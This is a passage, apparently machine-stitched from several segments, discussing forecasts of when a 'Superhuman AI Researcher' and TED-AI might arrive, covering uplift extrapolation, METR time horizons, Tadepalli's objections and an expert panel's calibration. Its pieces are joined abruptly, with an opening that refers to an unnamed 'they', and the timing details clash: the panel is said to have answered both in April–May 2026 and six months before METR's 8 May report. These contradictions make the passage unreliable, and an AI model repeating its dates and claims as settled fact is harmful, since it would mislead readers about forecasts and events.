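1. *Extending recent trends.* One calculation assumes that progress continues at its recent pace with no further acceleration, and reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Other simple trends give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.
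2. *Filtering their model.* They ran their existing model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs that matched the new estimate. Their median date was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later.

The filtering assumes that the model's structure is right and only its settings were wrong. But the model gave the outcome less than a 4 percent chance, so its structure may be wrong too, and the group has not settled on an explanation. The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them depend on data about the same company.

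One simple trend is in uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's researchers or programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolate uplift − 1, which is zero when AI gives no help. If uplift is 1.5 and this quantity doubles every six months, uplift will be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months. They prefer this to extrapolating METR's time horizon because nobody knows what horizon would allow AI to replace a company's programmers. But some uplift figures are staff estimates of their own gains, which Lifland and colleagues acknowledge may be too high.

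The forecast dates also change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he still gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises the most important objection, which is that METR's measurement of the speed of AI research is evidence about the Superhuman AI Researcher but not about the step from there to TED-AI. People who expect a long wait usually think this step needs something AI research alone cannot supply, such as data from other kinds of work. On that view, even a perfect measurement of research speed would not tell us when TED-AI will arrive. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments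 caused much of the acceleration. If so, the present pace depends on a resource that companies may not be able to keep expanding as quickly.

The panel's forecasts seem to have the opposite fault. Its members answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when METR's 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, almost exactly what the old seven-month doubling time would give, but did not expect eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings, so if 2030 means the middle of that year, each doubling would take almost three years. The superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 15 months. Unless respondents answered the two questions separately, they were forecasting a sharp slowdown that had not appeared in the data.

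AI had nearly reached the year-end forecast before the survey closed. On 8 May METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If Naam's later extrapolation is roughly right, the leading models had passed eight hours by September.

The panel had already been cautious a year earlier. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI laboratories. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so the forecast event happened about a year after the report. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty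 accounted for the other half.

The two groups' forecasts differ partly because the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, which changed some well-known forecasts. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics were unmoved. A new survey would probably produce earlier dates, but the panel does not always change its forecasts much in response to new evidence. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, its experts raised their average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 by only 0.2 on a ten-level scale.
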